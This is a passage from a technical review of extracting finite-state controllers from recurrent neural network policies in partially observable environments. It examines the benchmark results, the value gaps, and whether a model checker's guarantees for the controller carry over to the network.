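A controller with too little memory may have to choose randomly, but the entropy test treats random choices as a sign of poor training. In the Grid benchmark, an agent starts in a random cell of a square grid and has to reach the top right corner, without seeing anything until it arrives. A one-node controller that always takes the same action gets stuck at a wall from most cells. One that picks right or up with equal probability always reaches the corner eventually, taking 3.69 steps on average on a 3 × 3 grid. A two-node controller that alternates between right and up takes 2.88.

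The one-node controller therefore needs more memory, and further training would not help. With four possible actions, an even mix of two has an entropy of exactly 0.5, so at $\eta = 0.5$ the loop only just correctly adds memory. If the controller gave the other two actions a probability of 1% each, the entropy would be 0.57 and the loop would retrain instead.

Random choices can also come from the teacher. Carr and colleagues describe a network trained on three short recordings in their five-state environment. Two of the recordings begin with "up" and one with "down", so the network chooses "up" with probability 0.67. This fits the data perfectly, but the entropy of the choice is 0.92. More recordings of the same teacher would not reduce it, because the teacher's choice depends on a state that the network cannot observe. Retraining helps only if it changes the teacher's behaviour, which is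 the purpose of the linear program.

A confident choice is just as hard to interpret. Two different networks for the corridor can lead to the same controller, which always turns left with an entropy of 0. The first network stores the cue, but extraction with a single node loses it. The second never learned to use the cue and always turns left itself. The loop adds memory in both cases, which helps with the first network, but the second needs more training.

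No test of the controller alone could distinguish these cases, but running the networks in the environment would, because the first would almost always reach the goal and the second would crash half the time. Such a simulation takes little compute, but the three papers report no success rates for the networks themselves.

The threshold also means something different in each environment, because the entropy depends on the number of actions. The largest version of RockSample has 13 actions. A rover that cannot tell good rocks from bad might drill half the time and drive on otherwise. An even choice between two of the 13 actions has an entropy of only 0.27, so the loop would add memory, even though the rover's problem is a lack of training data in which it checks the rocks.

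Averaging can also hide a bad decision. Suppose a poorly trained network chooses left or right with equal probability at the junction in the corridor. With three possible actions (forward, left and right), this choice has an entropy of 0.63. But the cue and the corridor are also critical, and there the agent always drives forward, with an entropy of 0. The average is 0.21, so the loop adds memory although the network needs training. Using the highest entropy in the counterexample instead of the average would catch this case, but a single unimportant pair could then send the loop back to training.

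Carr and colleagues tested the connection between entropy and training on Navigation, RockSample and Slippery, a patrol on a slippery grid. They fixed the bottleneck at one, two or three units and repeatedly added training data, without using the entropy test. The controllers' choices became less random as the training set grew. Controllers with more memory made more random choices than those with less memory when there was little data, but less random choices when there was a lot.

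This supports the idea that too little data causes random choices. It is weaker evidence for the decision rule, because the 2020 preprint's version of the graph shows the entropy of the whole controller, not just of the critical pairs. The papers also do not compare the entropy test with simpler rules, such as always retraining or alternating between the two options, so it is unclear how much the test contributes to the loop's results.

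### The 2020 benchmarks

Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of retraining on every benchmark to find the best controller they could, not just one that met a fixed requirement. They compared the results with their own handcrafted controllers and two conventional solvers, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP. In Maze, an agent that senses only the adjacent walls must find the goal. The values for Maze and Grid are average costs, so lower is better. For Navigation, they are probabilities of reaching the goal without a collision. The last column gives the difference between the extracted controller and the best solver result.

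| Environment | States | Extracted controller (nodes) | Time | Handcrafted memory (nodes) | Best solver result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 4.33 (2) | 80 s | 4.31 (2) | 4.30 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2) | 14 | 5.34 (3) | 114 s | 5.31 (3) | 5.23 | 2.1% |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 13.29 (3) | 160 s | 14.40 (6) | 12.04 | 10.4% |
| Maze(10) | 38 | 23.02 (5) | 210 s | 100.21 (11) | none | – |
| Grid(3) | 9 | 2.90 (3) | 87 s | 2.90 (2) | 2.88 | 0.7% |
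| Grid(4) | 16 | 4.20 (7) | 124 s | 4.32 (3) | 4.13 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 5.91 (9) | 250 s | 6.62 (4) | 5.42 | 9.0% |
| Grid(10) | 100 | 12.92 (9) | 1,031 s | 13.63 (9) | none | – |
| Grid(25) | 625 | 35.32 (16) | 6,514 s | 531.05 (24) | none | – |
| Navigation(4) | 256 | 0.92 (8) | 160 s | 0.92 (8) | 0.93 | 1.1% |
| Navigation(5) | 625 | 0.95 (8) | 312 s | 0.92 (8) | none | – |
| Navigation(10) | 10,000 | 0.90 (8) | 2,561 s | 0.85 (4) | none | – |
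| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | 0.98 (9) | 8,173 s | 0.96 (4) | none | – |

The solvers were much faster than the loop on small problems but ran out of memory on larger ones. SolvePOMDP needed 2 seconds for Grid(5), while the loop took over four minutes. PRISM-POMDP could handle Navigation with 256 states but not with 625, while the loop produced a controller for 160,000 states in about two and a quarter hours. Larger grids were not always harder for the agent. It did better on the 20 × 20 grid than on any of the smaller ones, probably because obstacles are easier to avoid when there is more space.

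The table only partly supports Carr and colleagues' claim that the extracted controllers are within 2% of the optimum. Only seven of the 13 environments have a solver result for comparison. The gap is below 2% in four of these and just above 2% in Maze(2), but it is about 10% in Maze(5) and 9% in Grid(5). The figure for Navigation(4) is uncertain because PRISM-POMDP gave only bounds on the optimum, and the table lists the less favourable one.

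For Grid, one can work out a comparison by hand. Suppose the agent alternates between right and up, starting with right, and stays where it is when it hits a wall. From a cell $a$ columns and $b$ rows away from the goal, it needs $\max(2a-1,\,2b)$ steps. Averaged over all starting cells of an $n \times n$ grid except the goal, this is

$$\frac{n(8n-1)}{6(n+1)}.$$

For grids of size 3, 4 and 5, the formula gives 2.88, 4.13 and 5.42, matching the solver's results exactly. For Grid(10) and Grid(25), which the solvers could not handle, it gives 11.97 and 31.89. The extracted controllers are therefore worse than the optimum by at least 8% on Grid(10) and at least 11% on Grid(25), even though they have 9 and 16 nodes and the alternating controller has two.

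The calculation also helps explain the handcrafted controller's cost of 531.05 on Grid(25). This controller already had 24 nodes, so the number of nodes was not the problem, although Carr and colleagues say more memory would improve the poor results of handcrafted controllers in large environments. Either the nodes had the wrong connections or the network had not learned good actions for them. The bottleneck has an advantage here because it does not depend on a designer's guess about what to remember.

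Some reported numbers differ between the papers. For Navigation(10), the 2020 table lists 0.90 and the 2021 article lists 0.85 with the same running time, so one of the values is presumably a mistake. For the handcrafted controller with eight nodes on this grid, the 2019 paper reports a success probability of 0.81 after 1,805 seconds. The 2021 article reports 0.83 after 1,489 seconds, which is the time the 2019 paper gives for four nodes.

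### Training data that includes the task

The 2021 article also covers tasks with several stages. In Delivery, the agent must pick up an object at one location and take it to another in as few steps as possible. Slippery is the endless patrol from the previous section, with obstacles to avoid and moves that may carry the agent sideways.

These tasks require the agent to remember which location comes next. A cell halfway between the two locations looks the same whichever way the agent is travelling, but the correct move depends on the direction. An ordinary critical pair does not record this direction, so the loop can identify the cell where something goes wrong but not the stage of the task.

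Carr and colleagues solve this by combining the environment with the task automaton before training. The teacher then receives the automaton's state as well as the environment's, and critical pairs become triples of memory node, environment state and automaton state. Retraining can then start a run in the right cell and at the right stage of the task.

| Task | Without automaton | With automaton | PRISM-POMDP |
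|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 4 × 4 (steps) | 6.04 | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| Delivery, 5 × 5 | 8.13 | 8.04 | 8.00 |
| Delivery, 10 × 10 | 18.13 | 18.10 | out of memory |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 (probability) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Slippery, 5 × 5 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Slippery, 10 × 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | out of memory |
| Slippery, 20 × 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | out of memory |

The clearest improvement is on the small slippery grids. On the larger ones, the controllers already achieved probabilities close to 1, so they had little room to improve. The automaton made practically no difference in Navigation, which has only one stage. Each result comes from a single extraction, and Carr and colleagues note that extraction involves some randomness, so small differences, such as that between 18.13 and 18.10, may be due to chance. The article repeats the claim that the controllers are within 2% of the optimum, although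 the gap on the smallest slippery grid is 11% without the automaton and 6% with it.

The high values for Slippery are also surprising because the controller's action probabilities come from a softmax, so its probability of success on an endless patrol should be 0, for the same reason as with SIG's memory updates. A value of 0.98 is possible only if the very small probabilities became 0 somewhere between the network and the model checker. Carr and colleagues mention removing small probabilities only for a drawing of one controller. If they also removed them before checking, the result is valid for the controller without those probabilities.

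In Navigation, Slippery and RockSample, the number of critical states fell during retraining as the controllers improved. There was usually little progress after the eighth round. Finding the counterexamples and measuring the entropy took only 7 of the 312 seconds on the 5 × 5 Navigation grid. Adding memory nodes also improved the controllers, up to a point.

### Sound but not complete

Carr and colleagues describe the method as sound because a model checker verifies every controller before the loop accepts it. Even if the training data is poor or the entropy test leads to a poor choice, a controller that passes the check meets the requirement in the model. This guarantee does not automatically extend to the network.

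The method is incomplete, meaning it can fail to find a suitable controller even if one exists. Madani and colleagues showed that the underlying problem is undecidable, so no algorithm could avoid this for every POMDP. The loop therefore needs a stopping rule. Carr and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the improvement between rounds becomes too small.

The loop can sometimes detect an impossible requirement at the start, because if a teacher that sees the full state cannot meet it, no controller can. But a requirement that the teacher meets may still be impossible for a controller that sees only part of the state. Suppose the lamp in the hall is broken, so the robot has to guess where the dock is, and the requirement is to reach the dock with probability at least 0.9. The teacher knows where the dock is and reaches it with probability 0.95, but the robot reaches it with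 probability at most 0.475. The loop would retrain the network and add memory until it reached its limit, and the designer would not know whether the requirement was impossible or the loop had failed to find a good controller.

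## How much performance the discrete controller loses

A verified controller is of little use if it performs much worse than the network it came from. The value gap, $J_{\text{net}} - J_{\text{ctrl}}$, measures this loss, where $J_{\text{net}}$ is the network's value on a task and $J_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the controller's. Costs count as negative rewards, so a positive gap means the controller is worse.

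Fidelity measures how often the controller makes the same choices as the network after the same history. If the policies choose at random, one can average the overlap between their action distributions,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\sum_a \min\{\pi_{\text{net}}(a\mid h),\; \pi_{\text{ctrl}}(a\mid h)\}\Big],$$

over the histories $h$ that occur when the network acts. For deterministic policies, $F$ is the share of decisions on which the two agree.

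The corridor example shows that a controller with high fidelity can still have a large value gap. Suppose a network has learned the task perfectly and never crashes. A run has 12 decisions on average, ten of them in the corridor. The one-node controller that always turns left differs from the network on one decision in half of the runs, so its fidelity is $1 - 0.5/12$, or about 96%. But it crashes in those runs, so the value gap is 0.5. If the corridor took 100 steps on average, the fidelity would rise above 99% and the gap would still be 0.5.

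Suppose that the corridor has two equally safe lanes and the agent picks one at every step. The network always picks the left lane and the controller always picks the right, but the controller still stores the cue and turns correctly at the junction. They disagree on 10 of the 12 decisions, so fidelity is about 17%, but the value gap is 0.

Hudák and colleagues use "fidelity" to describe how well their controllers preserve the network's value. They report values, so their results concern the value gap.

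### The Lexpop experiment

Hudák and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of seven environments, which had up to 520,000 states. Training a network took about 23 minutes, and extracting a controller took between 2 and 8 minutes. They estimated each network's value with 512 parallel simulations, while the model checker computed the controllers' values exactly.

For comparison, Hudák and colleagues ran SAYNT, a solver that works directly on the environment model and uses no neural network. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Search and Explore*. SAYNT alternates between two existing methods. One searches through small deterministic controllers. The other explores the agent's possible beliefs, and wherever it has to stop, it assumes that the agent switches to the best small controller found so far. The controller search then uses the resulting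 policy to decide which actions to try first. SAYNT is deterministic, so Hudák and colleagues ran it only once per environment, with a 30-minute limit.

The table gives the interquartile mean for Lexpop, which is the average of the middle half of the ten results. The last three rows are probabilities of success. Maze-10 has rewards, and the other three models have costs, shown as negative numbers. (The two "netw" models are called "network" in the original, but they have nothing to do with neural networks.)

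| Model | States | States per observation | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (limit of 3 nodes) | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 218 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 4 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| netw-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 8 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| netw-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 32 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
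| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 585 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

SIG's controllers lost 0.01 to 0.03 on the three probabilities and 1% to 5% on the other tasks. Alergia's lost up to 0.03 on the probabilities and 4% to 10% on the other tasks.

These losses are small compared with the differences from SAYNT. On the five largest models, both kinds of controller beat SAYNT with a sign-test p-value of 0.00098, or $1/2^{10}$, so all ten controllers of each kind must have done better. On rocks-16, all ten did worse.

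Maze-10 is the only case where extraction changed the ranking. The networks scored higher than SAYNT, but the extracted controllers scored slightly below it. SIG's results also varied more on this model, with an interquartile range of 0.47 compared with 0.03 for the networks, so some controllers lost much more than average.

A designer can deal with this variation by extracting several controllers and keeping the best, as Carr and colleagues also suggest. This is safer with a model checker than with simulation, because the model checker computes each controller's value exactly. The highest of several simulated scores is probably too high, because luck helped make it the highest.

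### How precisely the simulations measure the gap

Only the network's value is uncertain, but that is enough to blur a small gap. For $n$ independent runs that each succeed or fail, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed success rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true probability. For 512 runs, this margin is 0.06, which is larger than every gap in the last three rows of the table.

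The actual margin is probably about half as large, at 0.03, because Hudák and colleagues report that the 512 simulations, which last 600 steps each, together usually yield more than 2,000 episodes. The published spread supports this. If each network had been tested on only 512 episodes, chance alone would make the middle half of the ten drone scores span about 0.03, but the reported span is 0.01.

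Averaging over ten networks, with 20,000 episodes in total, narrows the margin further, to about 0.01. The average gap of 0.03 on the drone model is therefore very likely real, but the gap of 0.01 on evade could be due to chance or rounding. On intercept, the Hoeffding margin is too wide because the success rate is so close to 1. A network that really failed in 2% of runs would fail about 40 times in 2,000 episodes and would not score 1.00, so the loss of 0.02 with Alergia is probably real too.

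However, the average is a poor guide to any single pair of network and controller. For someone who trains one network and extracts one controller, the margin of error is still 0.03 or more. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,400 runs, which is feasible with a fast simulator.

For rewards and costs, the margin of error also depends on how much the totals vary from run to run. Hudák and colleagues don't report this variation, so it is hard to say how precise the network's scores are on the first four models.

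The comparison has a bias that more runs would not remove. Hudák and colleagues count a simulated run of the network as a failure if it has not finished by the time limit. The model checker has no time limit, so the controller gets credit for later successes. On tasks with long runs, this understates both the network's performance and the value gap.

### Where the loss comes from

A controller can perform poorly because the network was weak, the extraction method imitated it badly, the recording lacked some rare situations, or the controller had too few nodes. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a value gap alone is not enough to identify which one applies.

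One can tell whether the network is weak only by comparing it with a better policy or with a bound on the best possible value. In Rocks-16, the clearest case, the SIG controller's cost is 11.79 higher than SAYNT's. The network accounts for 11.26 of this and the extraction for only 0.53, so a better extraction method would hardly help. Hudák and colleagues attribute SAYNT's advantage to its full knowledge of the model.

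The training method may also have limited the network's performance. The task has no discounting, but Hudák and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counted for only 37% of its value. They chose 0.995 because 0.99 changed the optimal policy significantly and 0.999 made learning unstable. Longer training would probably not have helped much, since most models were close to their final performance within the first 1,000 of 4,000 iterations. Larger networks also seemed unnecessary.

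When the solver does worse than the network, comparing them does not show how far the network is from the optimum. For netw-3-8-20, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a lower bound of 4.31 on the cost of any policy. The network's cost is 7.36, which might be close to the optimum or well above it.

Comparing two extraction methods on the same data can expose losses from poor imitation. Hudák and colleagues gave Alergia and SIG the same network and data, so any difference in value must come from the methods. SIG was significantly better on rocks-16, intercept-16 and both netw models. On netw-5-10-8, Alergia lost 1.20 with 11 nodes, while SIG lost 0.15 with at most three. Three nodes were enough for SIG, so Alergia's larger loss was not due to having too few nodes. Alergia had probably merged the wrong histories or kept too many apart, which leaves less data for each node.

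Some of the gap may not come from extraction. The controller imitates the network restricted to legal actions, but the network's own score comes from a simulator that replaces each illegal action with a random legal one. Hudák and colleagues could isolate this effect by also simulating the restricted network.

Extracting a controller again from a longer recording, with nothing else changed, would measure the effect of missing situations. Hudák and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model, so their results do not isolate this effect, but we can estimate its possible size. If each run stops after at most 601 steps, their million recorded steps contain at least 1,500 complete runs. A situation that occurs in one run in 1,500 could easily be missing, but it would lower a success probability by less than 0.001, even if the controller failed every time it occurred. No single situation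 this rare could explain the drone gap of 0.03.

Many different rare situations could together reduce performance. Evade has about 158,000 observations, so each appears only six or seven times on average in the recording, and some probably never appear. The controllers still lost almost nothing on this model, perhaps because SIG generalizes from similar observations and because the agent visits only a small part of the environment. Rare situations can reduce performance more when a single one affects a large part of the score, as when Koul and colleagues' Breakout machine failed to start the second board.

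The number of nodes is the hardest cause of the performance loss to separate from the others. The cleanest test replaces only the imitating network's discrete memory with a continuous one and keeps the rest of the network and its training data the same. Hudák and colleagues ran this test only on a family of related environments, where the continuous memory closed the gap. They also did not vary SIG's limit of three nodes on any of the seven models. Alergia's larger controllers were never clearly better than SIG's, which weakly suggests that the limit was not too strict.

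### Why three nodes are enough here

Three nodes can be enough for an environment with hundreds of thousands of states because the controller also reads the current observation, so its memory only has to supply what the observation leaves out.

In several of these models, the observations reveal a lot about the state. On average, only two states of evade share an observation, so the agent nearly always knows the state almost exactly. In rocks-16 and intercept-16, the averages are four and six, respectively. These averages are only a rough guide, because confusing states is harmless when they all require the same action, however many there are, but can be fatal when even two require opposite actions.

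Observations reveal much less about the state in Maze-10 and the drone model, which have 218 and 585 states per observation. These are two of the three models on which SIG lost the largest share of the network's value. This fits the idea that they need more memory, but the third model, netw-3-8-20, has only eight states per observation.

SIG's design also favours policies that need little memory. Hudák and colleagues made the imitating network larger than the original so that it could represent as much of the policy as possible without memory. During training, they randomly switched off some of its connections, including recurrent ones, to keep it from relying too much on memory. They limited the controllers to three nodes after finding that small controllers could approximate these policies, and the controllers may not use all three.

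Comparison with a memoryless controller would show how much those nodes contribute, but neither the main results nor the appendices include one. Hudák and colleagues could have produced one by setting SIG's limit to one. They only remark that on the large models SAYNT relies mainly on a memoryless policy that it finds at the start and then fails to improve. SAYNT's 0.40 on the drone model is therefore a rough memoryless reference, but the network's advantage over it could also come from random actions or a better search.

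A quick search can miss good memoryless controllers. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller search that later became part of SAYNT. On a small drone model, drone-4-1, the search found a memoryless controller with a value of 0.79 after 12 seconds and another with a value of 0.87 after two minutes.

Results on smaller models from the same families suggest that memory matters much more in some tasks than in others:

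| Model | States | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| drone-4-2 (probability) | 1,226 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| drone-8-2 (probability) | 13,000 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| rocks-12 (cost) | 6,553 | 42 | 20 |

The size of the smaller controller for drone-8-2 shows that it is memoryless, though Andriushchenko and colleagues do not label it that way. They count one table entry per action choice and one per memory update, so a memoryless controller for 3,195 observations needs 6,390 entries, which rounds to the reported 6,400. The better controller needs 237,000 entries.

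On these drone models, a controller without memory can achieve most of the performance, so three nodes could easily be enough. This is less certain for drone-2-8-1, where the average observation covers more than a hundred times as many states as in drone-8-2.

In rocks-12, memory cuts the cost by more than half. This suggests another explanation for the result on rocks-16, where the network did poorly and SIG lost only 1% of its value. The network may never have learned to use its memory well, in which case three nodes would be enough to copy it and the small value gap would reflect the network's weakness. A memoryless controller for rocks-16 with a cost close to 48 would support this explanation.

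Three nodes are not always enough, even in a tiny environment, so the number of states is a poor guide to how much memory a task needs. In Hallway, which has 61 states and 23 observations, the agent has to reach a target in as few steps as possible. The best deterministic memoryless controller takes 18.5 steps on average, according to the 2022 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues. A partial search of the three-node controllers reduced this to 14.9, while the larger belief-based controller in the 2023 paper takes 12.55.

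A larger controller is not necessarily better than a smaller one. On netw-3-8-20, the best belief-based controller in the 2023 paper has 40,000 table entries and a cost of 10, while SIG's three-node controllers have an average cost of 7.70. The belief exploration had to stop early, so much of the larger controller's policy is based on rough estimates.

### Adding nodes one at a time

Carr and colleagues measured the effect of memory more directly in 2021. They extracted controllers with increasing memory limits and plotted the probability of meeting the requirement, or the expected reward, against the limit. Each point shows the best controller from ten rounds of retraining.

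Raising the memory limit improved performance at first, but in most environments it made little difference beyond a limit of 6 to 8. On the smallest of the three Navigation grids plotted, performance levelled off at about 2, which the paper attributes to the smaller number of observations there. In the largest version of RockSample, a rover with the lowest limit cannot keep track of which rocks are worth drilling, so its best policy is to drill none and drive straight to the exit for a reward of 10.

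Carr and colleagues do not make it entirely clear what the limit counts. They label the axis "memory nodes" but use the same symbol for the number of units in the quantized bottleneck, so a limit of eight could allow thousands of nodes. The plateau therefore does not show that a controller with eight nodes is always enough.

Their controllers with handcrafted memory avoid this ambiguity because the number of nodes is fixed in advance. The table also includes a basic version, for which they give no node count.

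| Navigation grid | Basic version | 2 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Going from two nodes to eight improved none of the results and made the whole procedure take up to 80% longer. Carr and colleagues add that larger controllers may need more training data, and they suggest analysing the task beforehand to choose a lower limit.

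Such a curve may flatten because the task requires no more memory, or because the controller already performs as well as a mediocre network and extra nodes only copy the network's mistakes more precisely. If Carr and colleagues had simulated each network and drawn its success rate as a horizontal line across the plot, a plateau well below the line would suggest that extraction loses performance, and a plateau at the line would mean that only a better network could raise the controller's value.

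## Whether a result for the controller holds for the network

A model checker's result describes the extracted controller. Even if the controller satisfies a property and imitates the network, the result does not by itself show that the network satisfies the property.

A guarantee for the extracted controller does not automatically cover the network, though the wording of papers on extraction sometimes suggests that it does. In 2020, Carr and colleagues wrote that they wanted formal guarantees for policies represented by recurrent networks, but their guarantee covers only the Markov chain they check, which contains the controller.

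### A network that forgets

In the corridor example, the agent sees a cue, walks through a corridor that ends with probability 0.1 after each step, and has to turn to the cued side. Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number $h$. A right cue sets $h$ to 1 and a left cue sets it to −1. Each corridor step multiplies $h$ by 0.9. At the junction, the network turns right if $h$ is greater than 0.3 and left otherwise.

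If a quantized bottleneck rounds $h$ to −1, 0 or 1 after every step, the first corridor step turns 1 into 0.9, which rounds back to 1. Every later step therefore also starts from 1. The extracted controller has one node for each cue and stays in the same node throughout the corridor. The model checker correctly computes a crash probability of 0 for this controller.

Without the rounding, $h$ keeps shrinking. The table shows what happens after a right cue.

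| Corridor steps | Probability of a corridor at least this long | Network's $h$ | Network turns | Controller turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | right | right |
| 6 | 0.590 | 0.531 | right | right |
| 11 | 0.349 | 0.314 | right | right |
| 12 | 0.314 | 0.282 | left | right |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.122 | left | right |

The network crashes whenever a right cue is followed by 12 or more corridor steps. Half the cues are on the right, and the probability of 12 or more steps is 0.314, so the network's crash probability is $0.5 \times 0.314 \approx 0.157$, about three times the limit of 0.05. It never crashes after a left cue because $h$ stays at or below 0.3.

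The controller and the network differ on one decision, the turn, in 15.7% of runs. Runs average 12 decisions, so the two agree on about 98.7% of decisions. Rounding corrects the drift in the network's memory, and the controller is safe because it does not reproduce the network's fault. Zeng and colleagues saw similar drift on long strings.

### What "imitates" has to mean

The controller satisfies the property, so any doubt about the network concerns the claim that the controller imitates it. If this means that both policies have the same action probabilities after every history that can occur, the network satisfies the property too, because every possible run, and therefore every property, has the same probability under both policies.

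People measure agreement on most decisions in a recording, which is much weaker. An average does not show whether the few disagreements fall on harmless steps or on the turn at the junction. Even perfect agreement in a recording is not enough. If all the recorded corridors had 11 steps or fewer, the network and the controller would agree on every recorded decision but could still disagree in longer corridors.

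One can sometimes prove that the network and the controller always take the same actions. To do this, one assigns each memory node a region of hidden states in which the network always takes that node's action, then shows that each observation moves every point of a region into the region of the controller's next node. If the network starts in the region of the controller's initial node, it will take the same action as the controller at every step.

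In the corridor, the region for "right" would have to contain 1, lie entirely above 0.3, and contain $0.9h$ whenever it contains $h$. No such region exists, so attempting the proof reveals the fault. A network that doubled $h$ at each step and clipped the result to between −1 and 1 would pass with the region from 0.5 to 1, because it would map every value there to 1. Real hidden states have dozens of dimensions, and computing where the network maps a whole region is about as hard as verifying the network directly.

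### A bound on the difference

If the policies agree only approximately, one can still limit how far their results differ. Let $\omega_t$ be the history of observations and actions up to the decision at step $t$. The total-variation distance between the two action distributions after this history is

$$d(\omega_t) = 1 - \sum_a \min\{\pi_{\text{net}}(a\mid \omega_t),\; \pi_{\text{ctrl}}(a\mid \omega_t)\}.$$

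It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If the controller updates its memory at random, $\pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ averages over the nodes it might be in. For any event $E$ that the first $H$ steps decide, such as a crash within $H$ steps,

$$\big|P_{\text{net}}(E) - P_{\text{ctrl}}(E)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[d(\omega_t)\big].$$

To see why, we run both policies side by side in two copies of the environment. As long as their histories are the same, we draw their actions jointly so that they match with the highest possible probability. The actions then differ with probability exactly $d(\omega_t)$. When they match, we move both copies to the same next state.

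The runs stay identical until the first mismatch. The probability that the first mismatch occurs at step $t$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[d(\omega_t)]$, so the probability of a mismatch anywhere in the run is at most the sum of these bounds over all steps. In runs without a mismatch, the event happens under both policies or under neither, so only runs with a mismatch can contribute to the difference between the event's probabilities under the two policies.

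The expectation can be over the network's histories or the controller's, but the choice must be the same at every step. With the network's histories, the average of $d$ is $1 - F$, where $F$ is the fidelity defined in the previous section. An average disagreement of 0.5% per decision allows a difference of $50 \times 0.005 = 0.25$ over 50 steps. The average alone cannot give a better bound, because the network might match the controller in three quarters of runs and make one fatal mistake in each of the others.

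If the disagreement is at most 0.5% after every history, the policies choose the same actions for 50 steps with probability at least $0.995^{50}$, which improves the bound slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22. The effect on rewards is larger because, if each step can earn between 0 and 1, a mismatch can change the total by up to 50. An average disagreement of 0.5% therefore allows the expected total to differ by up to $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$.

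For the corridor network, the expected number of disagreements per run is 0.157, which is exactly the difference in crash probability. This controller never crashes, but that proves a network meets the 5% limit only if the expected number of disagreements is at most 0.05. With 12 decisions per run, this requires a fidelity of at least 99.6%.

The bound can also be useless. In the version of the corridor with two equally safe lanes, the policies disagree on ten decisions per run, so the bound is 10, even though their crash probabilities are equal.

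### Runs with no fixed length

If runs end by themselves, $H$ need not be fixed. If $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$ after every history that the controller can produce, the difference is at most $\varepsilon$ times the controller's expected number of decisions, which the model checker can compute. In the corridor, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives a bound of 0.012. However, a sample of histories cannot establish that the condition holds for all of them.

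For an endless patrol, the sum usually grows without limit. As with the forgetful controller, a tiny chance of a fatal mistake at each step is enough to reduce the network's probability of satisfying the patrol property to 0, even when the controller's is 1.

Limiting the number of rounds may not help much either. If the corridor network has to complete ten rounds, it crashes at some point with probability 0.82. The bound is 1.57, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

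### Using the controller instead of the network

If the controller itself chooses the actions, there is no need to know how well it imitates the network, because the network was only a means of finding the controller. Carr and colleagues use this argument to justify calling their method sound, and Hudák and colleagues also treat the controller as the final product.

Replacing the network with the controller can lower performance, and the value gap measures the loss. In the experiments of Hudák and colleagues, the gap was at most 0.03 for the three tasks measured by a probability of success. In the corridor, the controller performed better than the network. Their largest model had 520,000 states, so with three memory nodes the product chain has up to 1.6 million pairs of a state and a memory node.

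The controller needs discrete observations while it runs. If the network processes camera images, the part that turns images into symbols has to stay in the system, and only the memory and the action rule become a table.

Using the controller as a monitor that overrides the network whenever the two disagree makes the network redundant if both policies are deterministic, because the system always takes the controller's action. Overriding the network only in selected situations creates a new policy, which would have to be verified separately.

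### Simulating the network

Simulation works for any network architecture and requires no extraction. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator follows the environment model. The result is a confidence bound, so there is always some chance that it is wrong.

A hundred runs of the corridor network would be enough to show that it exceeds the 5% crash limit. They would produce about 16 crashes, and a policy that crashed in exactly 5% of runs would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of crashing that often.

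Rare failures take more runs to detect. If the network's threshold were 0.0055 instead of 0.3, it would forget a right cue only after 50 or more corridor steps, and its crash probability would be 0.0029. In that case, 512 runs, the minimum in Hudák and colleagues' experiments, would have a 23% chance of containing no crash.

If $n$ runs contain no crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. It takes about 3,000 crash-free runs to show that the probability is below 0.001, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. In the corridor, three million runs take 36 million steps, about 35 times as many as in a Lexpop recording. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many runs.

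A verified controller can make the simulation more efficient. The simulation runs the network and the controller side by side with matched actions, as in the proof of the bound, and records only the difference in their outcomes. Adding the average difference to the controller's exact crash probability gives an estimate of the network's.

The controller for the robot in the hall has a crash probability of exactly 0.05. If a network departs from it in 1% of runs, ten thousand ordinary simulations of the network would estimate the network's crash probability with a standard error of about 0.002. The same number of paired runs would reduce the standard error to 0.001 or less, because the difference between the two outcomes would be zero in 99% of them.

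Paired runs also limit how much any property's probability can differ between the controller and the network. If 3,000 complete runs contain no mismatch, then with 95% confidence the probability of a mismatch is at most 0.001, and so is the difference for every property of such runs.

Runs that never end are a problem here too. A cautious approach is to stop each run after a fixed number of steps and count the unfinished ones as crashes. This barely affects the result in the corridor, where almost every run ends within 100 steps. But no number of finite runs can show that a patrol will continue forever.

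### Verifying the network over a fixed number of steps

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, developed a method that checks the network itself. It applies to recurrent networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fixed number of steps, the method unrolls the recurrent network into a feedforward one that has a layer for each step and computes exactly the same output.

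The method then encodes the unrolled network, the environment and the negation of the requirement as a mixed-integer linear program. Each ReLU gets a binary variable for whether it is on or off. Any solution to the program is a run that violates the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds for every starting state in the given set.

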